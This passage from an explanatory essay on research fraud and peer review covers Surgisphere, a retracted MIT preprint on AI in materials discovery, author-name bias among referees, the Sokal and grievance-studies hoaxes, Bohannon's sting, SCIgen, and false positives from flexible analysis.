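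On 28 May more than 100 researchers, led by the statistician James Watson, published an open letter to the authors and *The Lancet*'s editor. Watson worked at a research unit in Bangkok that was running its own trial of hydroxychloroquine, so he had reason to read the paper closely. The researchers asked for the data and the names of the hospitals, and pointed out that patients on different continents were suspiciously alike. *The Guardian* found that the paper counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the official national total was 67. Surgisphere said this was because it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong region. The newspaper then contacted seven hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney whose patients should have been in the database, and none had heard of the company.

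Mehra and his co-authors commissioned an outside audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. On 4 June both journals retracted the papers, *The Lancet* only 13 days after publication. Mehra, Ruschitzka and a third author, without Desai, requested the *Lancet* retraction because they could no longer vouch for the data. The notice in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which Desai did sign, acknowledged that not all the authors had been given access to the raw data.

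Nobody outside Surgisphere has shown that its database existed as described. Randomised trials that did not rely on Surgisphere's data later found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital patients, so the doctors who doubted the drug's benefits were right.

### The preprint on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* online as a preprint, before peer review. He had submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no journal ever published it.

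Toner-Rodgers described a large American company that had given an AI tool for designing new materials to 1,018 of its scientists, in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, but most enjoyed their work less. Economists had very little direct evidence on whether AI would speed up research, and a randomised trial in an industrial laboratory seemed to provide it. The scientists' unhappiness also made the story more interesting than if all the results had been good.

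*The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings. David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, two of MIT's most prominent economists, praised the work, and Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. Neither was a co-author, though the paper thanked both in a footnote. Economists can judge from a manuscript whether a question matters and whether the design would answer it. Autor and Acemoglu could not tell from the manuscript any better than other readers whether the company had run the trial, but outsiders could easily take their praise as a guarantee of the data.

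In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research asked the two economists, Acemoglu and Autor, how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his questions and took the matter to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same in a joint statement. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the preprint, and when he did not, the university asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. He had already left MIT.

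MIT refused to disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law. Outsiders know that the university rejected the data but not what its investigators found, so there is much less public evidence than in LaCour's case. The confidentiality also meant that the paper circulated for three months after the review began without a public warning from MIT. In March the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, issued a report on AI and work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists that report among the documents on the case.

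### How an author's name changes a referee's verdict

These episodes suggest that a famous name makes people less critical, but they cannot show how much less, because nobody knows how referees would have treated the same papers from unknown authors. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly.

The research team used a real finance manuscript by two of its members, Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. The year before the study, Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The team invited about 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript for a real journal. The invitation named only Smith in one version, only Inoua in another, and no author in a third.

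More researchers agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. Admirers of Smith might have volunteered more readily, which could have distorted a simple comparison of the reports. To prevent this, the team took people who had accepted the anonymous invitation and randomly gave them the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

| Author shown on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
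|---|---|
| Vernon Smith, Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua, early-career researcher | 65% |

The text was identical, so the names account for the 42-percentage-point gap between Smith and Inoua. Hiding both names removed Inoua's disadvantage as well as Smith's advantage, since the anonymous paper did much better than the one under Inoua's name.

A referee could defend some of this deference, because Smith's long record is evidence about parts of the study that a referee cannot see, such as whether the author was careful. But a referee who believes a paper because of its author gives the editor little information that isn't on the title page. The experiment used only one manuscript and one pair of authors, whose names may suggest more than a difference in fame. It shows that a name can change a verdict a great deal, but the size of the effect may well differ in other fields.

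### The arithmetic of shared reliance

Suppose that a dataset has a serious fault and that anyone who examines the original records has a 50% chance of noticing it. If three people examine them independently, the probability that all three miss the fault is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or 12.5%. Now suppose that one person examines the records and two others endorse the paper because they trust that person. The paper has three endorsements, but the fault gets through 50% of the time, exactly as it would with one. If all three rely on a dataset that none of them has seen, the fault gets through every time.

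The difference matters to a reader who is deciding what to believe. Say that one dataset in ten has such a fault and that sound datasets always pass. After three independent checks, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.125 / (0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9) ≈ 1.4%.

The chance of a fault falls only to about 5.3% after a single check, and it stays at 10% if nobody checked. A reader who mistakes three trusting endorsements for three independent checks may therefore think a fault is about seven times less likely than it is.

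Trust can also make people check less often. Suppose an author who knows that nobody else will examine the records always examines them, but misses the fault half the time. Now suppose there are three authors, and each looks only one time in five because they expect the others to do it. Each then has a 10% chance of catching the fault, and the probability that all three miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, compared with 50% for the single author.

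These figures are invented, and they apply only to faults in the underlying data. Coppock did check LaCour's code, and he and Green might have caught a mistake in the statistics. Several endorsements are stronger evidence than one when the endorsers have examined different things or examined the same thing separately, but a reader of the finished paper can rarely tell whether they did.

### Trust and the cost of a phone call

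Michael Ross, a political scientist at UCLA, told Bartlett that scholars who collaborate naturally divide the work and that "a certain amount of trust is essential". He was right, and Goodstein had defended Schön's co-authors on much the same grounds. Coppock thought the canvassing paper had received more scrutiny than most. He said researchers learn to look for someone who has slightly altered a disappointing number, but find it very hard to defend against someone who has invented the whole dataset. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had written about the paper, was surprised by the size of the effect but did not think of fabrication. He called this a failure of imagination (Gelman 2015, *In my previous post on the topic I expressed surprise*).

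Simple checks could have exposed the problem without repeating LaCour's study. Anyone with access to the Qualtrics account could have seen within a few clicks when the surveys had gone out. Green could have asked for an invoice from the survey firm or emailed one of the funders. Broockman had phoned the same firm in December 2013 to ask about a survey of his own, but he did not mention LaCour. When he and Kalla finally asked about LaCour's project, they discredited it within an afternoon.

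A letter to one Australian hospital or a look at the country's published death count would have raised doubts about Surgisphere. MIT's economists could have asked to speak in confidence to someone at the company described in Toner-Rodgers's paper, or shown the manuscript to a materials scientist before praising it.

Whether a check works can depend on how the person checking contacts the source. LaCour appears to have forged an email from an employee he had invented, and Fleischer believed he had watched the data come in. A co-author who had written to the address LaCour supplied might have received a reassuring answer. Broockman and Kalla learned the truth because they contacted the firm directly.

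Once a fraud is known, it is easy to see which phone call would have exposed it, but spending a few hours checking every paper would be a great deal of work. Broockman warns against regulating all research to prevent rare events. He told Retraction Watch that outright fraud would not be among his top five reasons why research falls short of the truth. A reasonable compromise is to check the origin of the data when a single person or company controls them and the result is likely to change what other people do. After the Surgisphere affair, *The Lancet* began to require that more than one author had directly accessed and verified the data. If a company is involved, one of those authors must be from the academic team. Green now works with teams instead of relying on one person for the data, and his collaborators date-stamp their materials and share files that run from the first inputs to the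 final results.

The greater obstacle to checking is often social. The criminologist Justin Pickett never saw the raw data behind a paper he wrote with Eric Stewart, a senior scholar to whom he felt he owed his career. According to *The criminologist accused of cooking the books*, in The Chronicle of Higher Education, asking to see the data would have been unusual in a relationship like theirs. When Stuart Buck publicly questioned Toner-Rodgers's preprint, people complained that he had been unkind and had not followed proper etiquette. Ten years earlier, Broockman's friends had warned him to expect much the same reaction. A journal can prevent some of this tension by asking everyone for data. When *Anaesthesia* did so for nearly every trial it reviewed, its editors did not have to tell any particular author that they were suspicious.

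## Hoax papers: imitating a field's language and conclusions

Unlike Schön and LaCour, hoaxers can explain afterwards which parts of a paper were nonsense and how the nonsense got past the editors. Hoaxes are therefore good evidence of how far a paper can get by imitating a field's language and conclusions, which is hard to isolate in cases of fraud. But hoaxers also choose the target and announce what the outcome means, so their claims need checking.

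### Sokal's article in *Social Text*

Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, wrote the best-known hoax paper, "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity". *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, published it in 1996 in a special issue on the "Science Wars", a quarrel about how far society shapes scientific knowledge. Sokal claimed that quantum gravity, the still speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, had profound political implications, all of them progressive.

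Alan Sokal revealed his hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca*, in an article titled *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, and explained that he had built its argument from steps that did not follow from one another. He began with some controversial philosophical remarks by the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr, and asserted that quantum physics agreed with postmodernist philosophy. He then used vague talk of "nonlinearity" and "flux" to connect French theorists with pieces of physics. From there he jumped to the claim that science had abolished objective reality, and concluded that science should serve political strategy and that mathematics needed revising.

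Readers needed very little mathematics to catch some of the jokes. The axiom of equality says that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members, and Sokal compared it to equality in feminist politics. He also paired the axiom of choice, which concerns choosing one member from each set in a collection, with the "pro-choice" position on abortion. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in *Sokal's Hoax* that much of the physics was accurate, but that Sokal had mixed in howlers, most of which any physics undergraduate would have caught. The quotations and references were all real, so an editor who looked up a footnote would have found that it matched the source.

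Sokal wanted to know whether a leading journal would print nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' politics. *Swallow Hard*, an essay on the affair, says that he cited the editors as authorities. Four of *Social Text*'s editors approved the article in house, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Sokal's hoax twenty years on* (2017). The journal did not use outside referees at the time. New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair* reports that the editors later argued that theirs was a journal of open inquiry and that nobody had offered the article as a contribution to physics.

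Bruce Robbins, one of the journal's two co-editors, gave up part of that defence in *On Being Hoaxed*. He conceded that the editors should have shown the article to a physicist, and that they had let it pass as one physicist's opinion, "philosophically and stylistically awkward but politically convenient".

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who had an article in the same issue, also failed to recognize the hoax. He wrote in a letter to Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996) that he had taken Sokal for a physicist who did not know the history of his own field and had fallen back on postmodern jargon. Sympathetic readers could thus attribute the bad writing to an outsider's enthusiasm.

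The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that research depends on trust and that Sokal had abused it. In the same set of letters, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel agreed that a referee has to take the results of experiments on trust. But Sokal had instead offered an argument, they said, and everything wrong with it was in the text. This is a good answer, except that the editors of *Social Text* could not judge the physics. They could still have noticed that the conclusions did not follow.

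Sokal at first claimed that his experiment showed intellectual laziness in parts of the American academic left. A year later, in a passage that the sociologist al-Gharbi quotes, he wrote more cautiously that publication proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had failed in their duty. They had printed an article on quantum physics because it came from an ally, flattered their views and attacked their enemies, though they admitted they could not understand it. Sokal added that this did not prove that cultural studies was nonsense, or even that its standards were generally lax.

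Weinberg raised a different difficulty in *Sokal's Hoax*. Suppose a trade union economist sends a conservative magazine an argument against raising the minimum wage that the economist believes is false, and the magazine prints it. The argument might still be sound. A hoaxer therefore has to show that the paper was bad, not just that its author disbelieved it.

Sokal thought the contents of his article were a bigger scandal than its acceptance. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, he called it an annotated bibliography of nonsense by prominent intellectuals. Readers can look up the passages it cites and judge them whether or not any editor was fooled. Critics did so and accused him of misreading many of them.

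### The grievance studies papers

In 2017 the mathematician James Lindsay and the philosopher Peter Boghossian (not Sokal's defender Paul Boghossian) published a hoax called "The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct". The journal charged authors to publish and had lax standards, and the pair later accepted that the hoax showed little about gender studies. They then began a larger project with Helen Pluckrose, a humanities scholar. They planned to submit papers to ranked, peer-reviewed journals and never pay a fee. Their targets were fields such as gender studies and critical race theory, which they labelled "grievance studies" because they thought these fields put political complaints ahead of truth.

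The three published their results in October 2018 in Areo, an online magazine that Pluckrose edited. They had written 20 papers in ten months. Journals had accepted seven and published four of those. They were still trying to publish another seven when journalists exposed the project, and had given up on the remaining six.

They first tested whether respected gender-studies journals would publish obvious hoaxes. Their early papers failed, and by November 2017 they had concluded that the journals would not. They then read the literature, followed referees' advice and learned to write as specialists do. They began each paper with a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, then looked for real publications they could bend to support it.

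Geoff Cole, a cognitive scientist at the University of Essex, interviewed Pluckrose and reported in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023) that she and her two collaborators together spent about 155 hours a week on the project. The political scientist Daniel Drezner compared them to schoolchildren in a story who have to master a subject before they can program a computer to do their homework in it.

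### What the referees of the dog park paper could see

*Gender, Place and Culture*, a journal of feminist geography, accepted a paper by "Helen Wilson" of the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative. Both the researcher and the institute were invented. Wilson claimed to have watched dogs in three parks in Portland, Oregon, for about 1,000 hours over a year, examined the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs, and asked owners about their own sexuality. She reported that people stepped in more often when a male dog mounted another male than when he mounted a female. From this she argued that dog parks are places where people condone rape, and that people's behaviour there reflects their attitudes to women and gay men.

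One referee called the paper "incredibly innovative" and said the fieldwork contributed immensely to its value. Another recommended minor revisions. By the hoaxers' account, the only detail that surprised a referee was the rate Wilson reported, one "dog rape" an hour. The editor chose the paper as one of twelve lead articles to mark the journal's 25th anniversary.

The referees could not tell whether anyone had actually made the observations in the parks. Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian later replied to critics that the numbers alone should have made the referees suspicious: "the data weren't just fabricated; they were preposterous." They compared themselves to people who test border security by travelling on fake passports.

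Cole (2021), in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, disputed both points. He argued that ten thousand dogs in 1,000 hours is ten an hour, which is not many for a city park, and cited a real study in which researchers observed dogs mating over twelve months. He also argued that referees assume authors are honest, unlike border guards, who expect false passports.

Cole is right that the referees had good reason to trust the count. The hoaxers have a better case on the interpretation, which the referees had less reason to praise because it would have been doubtful even if Wilson had made every observation. Owners might separate two males because they expect a fight, or leave a male and a female alone because one of them is neutered. A referee could have raised either possibility without suspecting fraud. An editor could also have asked which ethics board had approved questioning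 strangers about their sexuality.

The deception came to light outside peer review. A social media account that mocks weak scholarship drew attention to the paper, and journalists who looked for Wilson and her institute found no credible trace of either. The three confessed after the journal asked Wilson to prove her identity and *The Wall Street Journal* took up the story.

### Milder papers than their authors described

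The hoaxers told the public that the dog park paper recommended training men the way people train dogs. Cole checked the papers and found that they often did not contain what the hoaxers said they did. The dog park paper describes the "dog training" as purely metaphorical and says that men might be metaphorically "shocked" out of accepting sexual violence.

Another paper suggested inviting white students to sit on the floor or wear light chains as a voluntary simulation, though it has been described as proposing to chain them to the floor. No journal had accepted the paper, but the philosophy journal *Hypatia* had encouraged its fictional author to keep revising it.

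A third paper, accepted by the journal *Sex Roles*, described men at a Hooters restaurant, where waitresses wear revealing clothes. The hoaxers said the paper treated ordinary male attraction to women as a problem. But their invented field notes included violent sexual remarks by customers, which an editor could reasonably find objectionable.

The most famous claim was that *Affilia*, a journal of feminist social work, had accepted a rewritten chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Cole ran the paper through two plagiarism checkers, and one found 0.2% similarity while the other found none. Because checkers can miss paraphrases, he also compared the ideas and found five in common, such as the need to avoid half-measures. According to al-Gharbi, a historian writing in *Haaretz* found that the borrowed chapter was one of the least ideological and racist parts of the book, and that even a Hitler scholar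 would not recognise the rewritten version. A different paper did contain a passage closely modelled on Hitler's description of noticing Jews everywhere, but with white people in place of Jews. *Sociology of Race and Ethnicity* rejected it, though a referee had found the author's self-criticism "refreshing".

Cole suspects that the hoaxers wrote their account in a hurry and misremembered their own papers, and he does not accuse them of lying. He calls this explanation speculation and has no direct evidence for it.

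Most journalists seem not to have checked. In *Airing Grievances*, Reilly (2021) found roughly forty news articles on the affair in the weeks after it broke. The vast majority used material from the hoaxers' press kit, and many repeated its language and arguments. Reporters had less excuse than the referees, because the papers were freely available online, while Wilson's field notes could not be inspected so easily.

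Cole also complained that the hoaxers never tested whether other people found their ideas absurd. He and a colleague showed 400 adults the hoaxers' own summary of a paper on "fat bodybuilding", in which people would display fat bodies without competing. Only 9.8% called the idea ludicrous, and most agreed with it. The criticism is fair, because the project depended on the ideas being absurd, but a survey of the public is a poor guide to what specialists should publish. The summary also left out the paper's challenge to the view that being fat is unhealthy.

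The three replied that their papers were not really hoaxes. They said a hoax is almost entirely nonsense, like Sokal's article, whereas they had imitated what the journals already printed. Cole pointed out that they had earlier written a magazine article explaining why they "hoaxed journals". The reply also makes their argument harder to defend. If a paper is a competent example of its field, its acceptance shows only that the journal publishes such work, and someone would still need other evidence to show that the work is bad.

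### What seven acceptances can show

The hoaxers concluded that they could publish almost anything if it fitted the field's moral views and showed knowledge of the literature. But they denied that academia as a whole was corrupt, and wrote that most scholarship is sound.

Lindsay later disclosed that the hoaxers had made 48 submissions to 29 journals, so their seven acceptances were a success rate of about 15%. Al-Gharbi also counts four invitations to revise as successes, which raises the rate to 23%. Some submissions were still undecided when the project ended, and the hoaxers expected at least ten acceptances in all, so the final rate might have been higher. Even so, journals rejected the papers far more often than "almost anything" implies.

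A low rate for each attempt can still let through a lot of bad work, because authors can try again. *Men & Masculinities* rejected the Hooters paper before *Sex Roles* took it. If each journal independently had a 15% chance of accepting a bad paper, the chance that at least one of five would do so is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56.

Under the confidentiality rules described earlier, the first four journals could not warn the fifth.

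The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz reassessed the experiment and found that journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often researchers cite their articles, were more likely to reject the papers. Leading journals reject most of what they receive, including good work, so the pattern would probably have appeared with honest papers too and may not mean that better journals recognized the hoax.

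Lagerspetz also found that papers claiming to report empirical data did better. Cole counts five papers with invented data, and journals accepted three of them (60%), compared with four of the other fifteen (27%). These numbers are too small to establish much. If data made no difference, at least three of the five would still be among the seven accepted papers about 21% of the time. The direction does make sense, since a journal that judged papers only by their politics would have little reason to prefer those with data. Some acceptances may therefore have depended on evidence that the referees could not have known was false.

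The results also varied by field. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman found that sociology journals rejected six papers out of six, while journals of gender and cultural studies accepted, or invited revisions of, 11 out of 15. Sociologists may be stricter. Al-Gharbi suggests another explanation: the hoaxers knew gender studies better and did not know how to write like sociologists, who rely much more on statistics. If so, the sociology journals rejected a poor imitation and might have accepted a better one.

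### What a control group would have required

A hoaxer who wants to know whether journals can tell good papers from bad ones must send them both. Suppose that journals receive equal numbers of sound and absurd papers and accept 15% of the absurd ones. If they accept 60% of the sound ones, then

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%

of what they print is sound. If they accept only 15% of the sound papers, half of what they print is absurd and their approval tells a reader nothing. The grievance studies results fit either story, because the project had no sound papers for comparison.

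To test whether journals favour agreeable conclusions, an experimenter would need to randomly assign referees one of two versions of a paper, with the same method but opposite conclusions. The psychologists Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz ran a similar experiment in *Publish or Politic* (1975). They sent referees a report on left-wing student activists and changed only whether the results made the activists look psychologically healthy. More liberal referees tended to prefer the version in which the activists looked healthy.

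To show that gender studies is worse than other fields, someone would also have to send equally flawed papers to journals in economics or medicine, written by people who could imitate those fields equally well. Outside specialists would have to rate the flaws beforehand without knowing which papers were fakes. The experimenter would have to decide in advance how many attempts to make and what would count as a success.

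The hoaxers told Cole's readers that rigorous papers for other disciplines would have taken several months each. That is a fair practical reason for not writing them, but a comparison with other disciplines is still necessary. Al-Gharbi notes that most earlier tests of this kind used control groups and kept accepted papers from being published.

### Hoaxes in science and computing

The journalist John Bohannon tried a similar experiment on scientific journals. *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013, describes how he sent versions of one fake paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish. Each version claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and listed an invented author at an invented African institute.

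Bohannon made up the data and also put in mistakes so serious that any competent biologist could have seen from the paper alone that the experiment proved nothing. He wrote that larger doses had a larger effect, but his graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The cells that received the molecule also received a lot of alcohol, which harms cells, and the comparison cells did not.

By the time he published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The others had apparently closed or had not yet decided. As al-Gharbi points out, more than 61% of the journals that made a decision accepted it, a far higher rate than the grievance studies papers achieved.

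Bohannon saw signs of review at only 106 of the journals that reached a decision, and about 74 of those (70%) accepted the paper. About 83 others accepted it with no review that he could detect. Most of the reviews dealt with layout and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway.

These figures do not describe scientific journals in general. Bohannon took many of his targets from a librarian's list of suspected predatory publishers, which collect fees and do little or no checking. Of the publishers on that list that completed the process, 82% accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those from a directory of supposedly respectable open-access journals. He sent nothing to subscription journals, so he could not say whether they would have done better. He also used only one basic paper and, unlike researchers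 who run planted-error tests, did not count how many of a set of known mistakes each reviewer reported.

In 2005 three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote a program called SCIgen that generates computer science papers. It fills sentence templates with randomly chosen technical terms, then adds graphs and references. The papers look real but are meaningless. A conference in Florida accepted one of them, "Rooter", although no reviewer had commented by the deadline. The organisers withdrew the invitation after the students revealed the hoax.

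Other people then used SCIgen in earnest, possibly to lengthen their lists of publications. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE began withdrawing more than 120 SCIgen papers from conference proceedings after the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé identified them. By 2021 Labbé and his colleague Guillaume Cabanac had found 243 publications generated wholly or partly by the program. A specialist would notice within a paragraph that the text was nonsense, so specialists probably did not read these papers carefully before they were published.

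Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian needed months of practice to imitate a field well, whereas SCIgen produced poor imitations with little effort. Language models may make good imitations easy to produce, which the later discussion of AI covers.

The Bogdanov affair is harder to classify. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers famous in France as television presenters, published several papers around 2001 on the state of the universe at the Big Bang, including in the respected journals *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*. In 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the papers were a reverse Sokal hoax. The brothers denied it and always maintained that the work was serious.

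The papers used real terms from quantum theory and topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching. The mathematical physicist John Baez argued that the sentences joining these terms made no sense. In one paper, the brothers claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings lines up with the initial singularity, the beginning of the universe. But the Big Bang did not happen at a particular place, so the pendulum has no direction to line up with. The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* later said the paper they had published did not meet the journal's standards.

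The University of Burgundy had required Igor to publish in refereed journals before awarding him a doctorate, so his examiners could rely on the journals' judgement. One of them, the MIT physicist Roman Jackiw, told *The New York Times* that the thesis showed some originality and "some familiarity with the jargon", and that this was all he asked. His standard had some basis, because examiners often read speculative work that they only partly follow, and correct use of technical terms is usually a sign that the author has studied the subject. That sign is no longer useful once someone can learn the terms without learning the physics.

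### No review, misplaced trust and agreeable conclusions

Hoaxes get through for different reasons, though people often treat them all as proof of political bias. In many cases no qualified person seems to have read the paper. This explains the acceptance of the "Rooter" paper and Bohannon's 83 acceptances without visible review, and probably part of the grievance studies results. Two experts reviewed a paper on feminism and artificial intelligence for one journal, and in their report they asked only that it be shortened and made to follow the house style.

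The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted another of their papers without any comments. Lindsay had written it in under six hours, partly with an online generator of teenage poetry. It is less clear what a referee should have objected to in this paper, since the journal publishes poems and a poem can be bad without making a factual error.

When two philosophers fooled the *Journal of Badiou Studies* with a nonsensical article, its editors blamed a lack of money and time. The philosopher Justin Smith concluded that the hoax reflected badly on journals with low editorial standards, not on any school of thought. An editor can avoid this failure by finding a specialist to read the paper, and by declining to publish it if nobody will.

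Referees who read a hoax paper and believed its invented data made the same mistake as the referees of Schön and LaCour. Physicists and political scientists have no better record of catching invented data, so this part of the hoax is weak evidence against gender studies in particular. Referees who trust an author's data can still criticise how the author uses them. One of the grievance studies papers claimed that four men had watched 2,328 hours of pornography and taken a psychological test before and after each session. A referee for *Porn Studies* wrote that it made no sense to do statistics on four people and asked for the numbers to be removed, but still very much wanted to see the paper published in some form.

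It is much harder to show that a paper passed because referees liked its style or politics. The hoaxers' best evidence is a paper that proposed making feminist and queer astrology part of astronomy, an idea even Cole accepts is ludicrous. Referees for *Women's Studies International Forum* called the project interesting and promising, and the journal invited a revised version of the paper. Similarly, a referee for *Fat Studies* quoted the claim that "a fat body is a legitimately built body" and added, "Absolutely agreed."

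But agreement with a paper's politics did not guarantee acceptance. A referee for *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic" to the politics of the paper based on *Mein Kampf* but recommended against publishing it. Comments like this show that referees shared an author's views, but showing that those views changed the verdict requires a comparison with a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. *Social Text* is the exception, because one of the editors who accepted the paper has admitted that its politics were convenient.

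## Published findings that failed to replicate

The earlier cases mostly involved invented data or deliberate nonsense. Journals have also published many unreliable findings by researchers who ran real experiments, reported real numbers and believed their conclusions. Competent referees approved these papers because the statistics looked correct, but they saw only the analysis the researchers had chosen to report. The researchers had often tried other analyses first.

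### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used standard methods to support a claim that could not be true. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7, then asked for their dates of birth. The students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

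"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) described an experiment in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students younger. The students were real and the reported numbers were accurate, so a referee who read only this first version would have had little to object to except the conclusion. Later in the paper, the three psychologists disclosed what they had left out. Other students had heard a third song, and all the participants had answered many other questions. The researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. The difference in age was also significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

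Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of analysing the same data. Psychologists who measure reaction times, for example, usually discard responses that are too fast to be genuine. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, Simmons and colleagues found that some researchers used cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds, while others dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can easily justify whichever one gives the better result.

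Every extra analysis is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance. To measure this, Simmons and colleagues generated random data with no real effect, 15,000 times for each of several choices a researcher might make. They counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
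| Nothing: one test, planned in advance | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group, then add 10 more per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs between men and women | 11.7% |
| Run three versions of the experiment and report all three or any two | 12.6% |
| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
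| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Researchers tend to underestimate the harm in checking results as they come in. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests again each time one person is added to each group, up to 50 per group, will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time.

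The 61% is the simulated false-positive rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms fully and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result. The simulation did not measure how often psychologists do this. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles quoted the paper to suggest that the psychological literature has a high rate of false positives, but no simulation can establish that. The rate for such a researcher could also be higher than 61%, because the simulation left out other common freedoms, such as excluding some participants or measuring more than two outcomes.

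Selective analysis, which means reporting only the analysis that worked, does not require bad intentions. The deliberate form is called p-hacking. Andrew Gelman and the statistician Eric Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. For example, she might notice a difference among the men in her sample, test it and report it. If the difference had appeared among the women, she would have tested that instead. She can truthfully tell a referee that she ran one test, but she had at least two opportunities to get a finding by chance.

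Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and show how the results change without any exclusions or adjustments. They also told referees to tolerate imperfect results more readily. A referee who expects every experiment to work rewards authors for hiding the ones that did not. *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) later particularly emphasized preregistration, which means recording an analysis plan before seeing the data.

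### How many significant findings are true

A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of significant findings are false. John Ioannidis, a physician who studies research methods, explained why in *Why most published research findings are false* (2005). The share of significant findings that are true, called the positive predictive value or PPV, is

PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + α).

Here α is the false-positive rate, and power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. R is the odds that a tested hypothesis is true.

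Suppose R is 0.25, so researchers test one true hypothesis for every four false ones, and power is 0.8. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 200 are true, and the studies detect 160 of them. The other 800 are false, and at a 5% false positive rate they produce 40 significant results. So 160 of the 200 significant findings are true, and the PPV is 80%.

If α rises to 0.61, the 800 false hypotheses produce 488 significant results. The share of significant results that are true (the PPV) falls to 160 out of 648, or about 25%. Flexible analysis would also detect some of the true effects that a single planned test missed, but even if it detected all 200, only 29% of the significant results would be true.

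The PPV, the share of positive findings that are true, also depends on the ratio of true to false hypotheses being tested, R. If only one hypothesis is true for every hundred false ones, the PPV is about 14%, even with α at 5% and no selective analysis. Surprising claims tend to have poor odds of being true, so a journal that prefers them will publish more false ones. We can't use the formula to calculate how much of any real literature is false, since nobody knows R for a whole field, but it shows that a field can nominally follow the 5% rule and still publish many false findings.

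### What journals leave out

In the first version of this example, 800 of the 1,000 studies find no significant effect. If journals publish only the other 200, every published result is significant, and, as Replication Index notes, significance no longer helps readers tell true results from false ones.

The missing studies matter most when several groups test the same idea. If 20 groups independently test a false hypothesis at the 5% level, the probability that at least one gets a significant result is

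1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If only the successful group publishes, readers see one positive study and no failures, although nobody has analysed anything selectively.

Publishing only positive results also exaggerates effects that are real. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups reaches significance only if the groups differ by at least about 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result from a study of that size will be at least twice the real effect. Researchers who use the published figure to plan their next experiment will recruit too few people.

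### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments that seemed to show that future events can influence people in the present. The article, *Feeling the Future*, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) call the most prestigious journal in social psychology.

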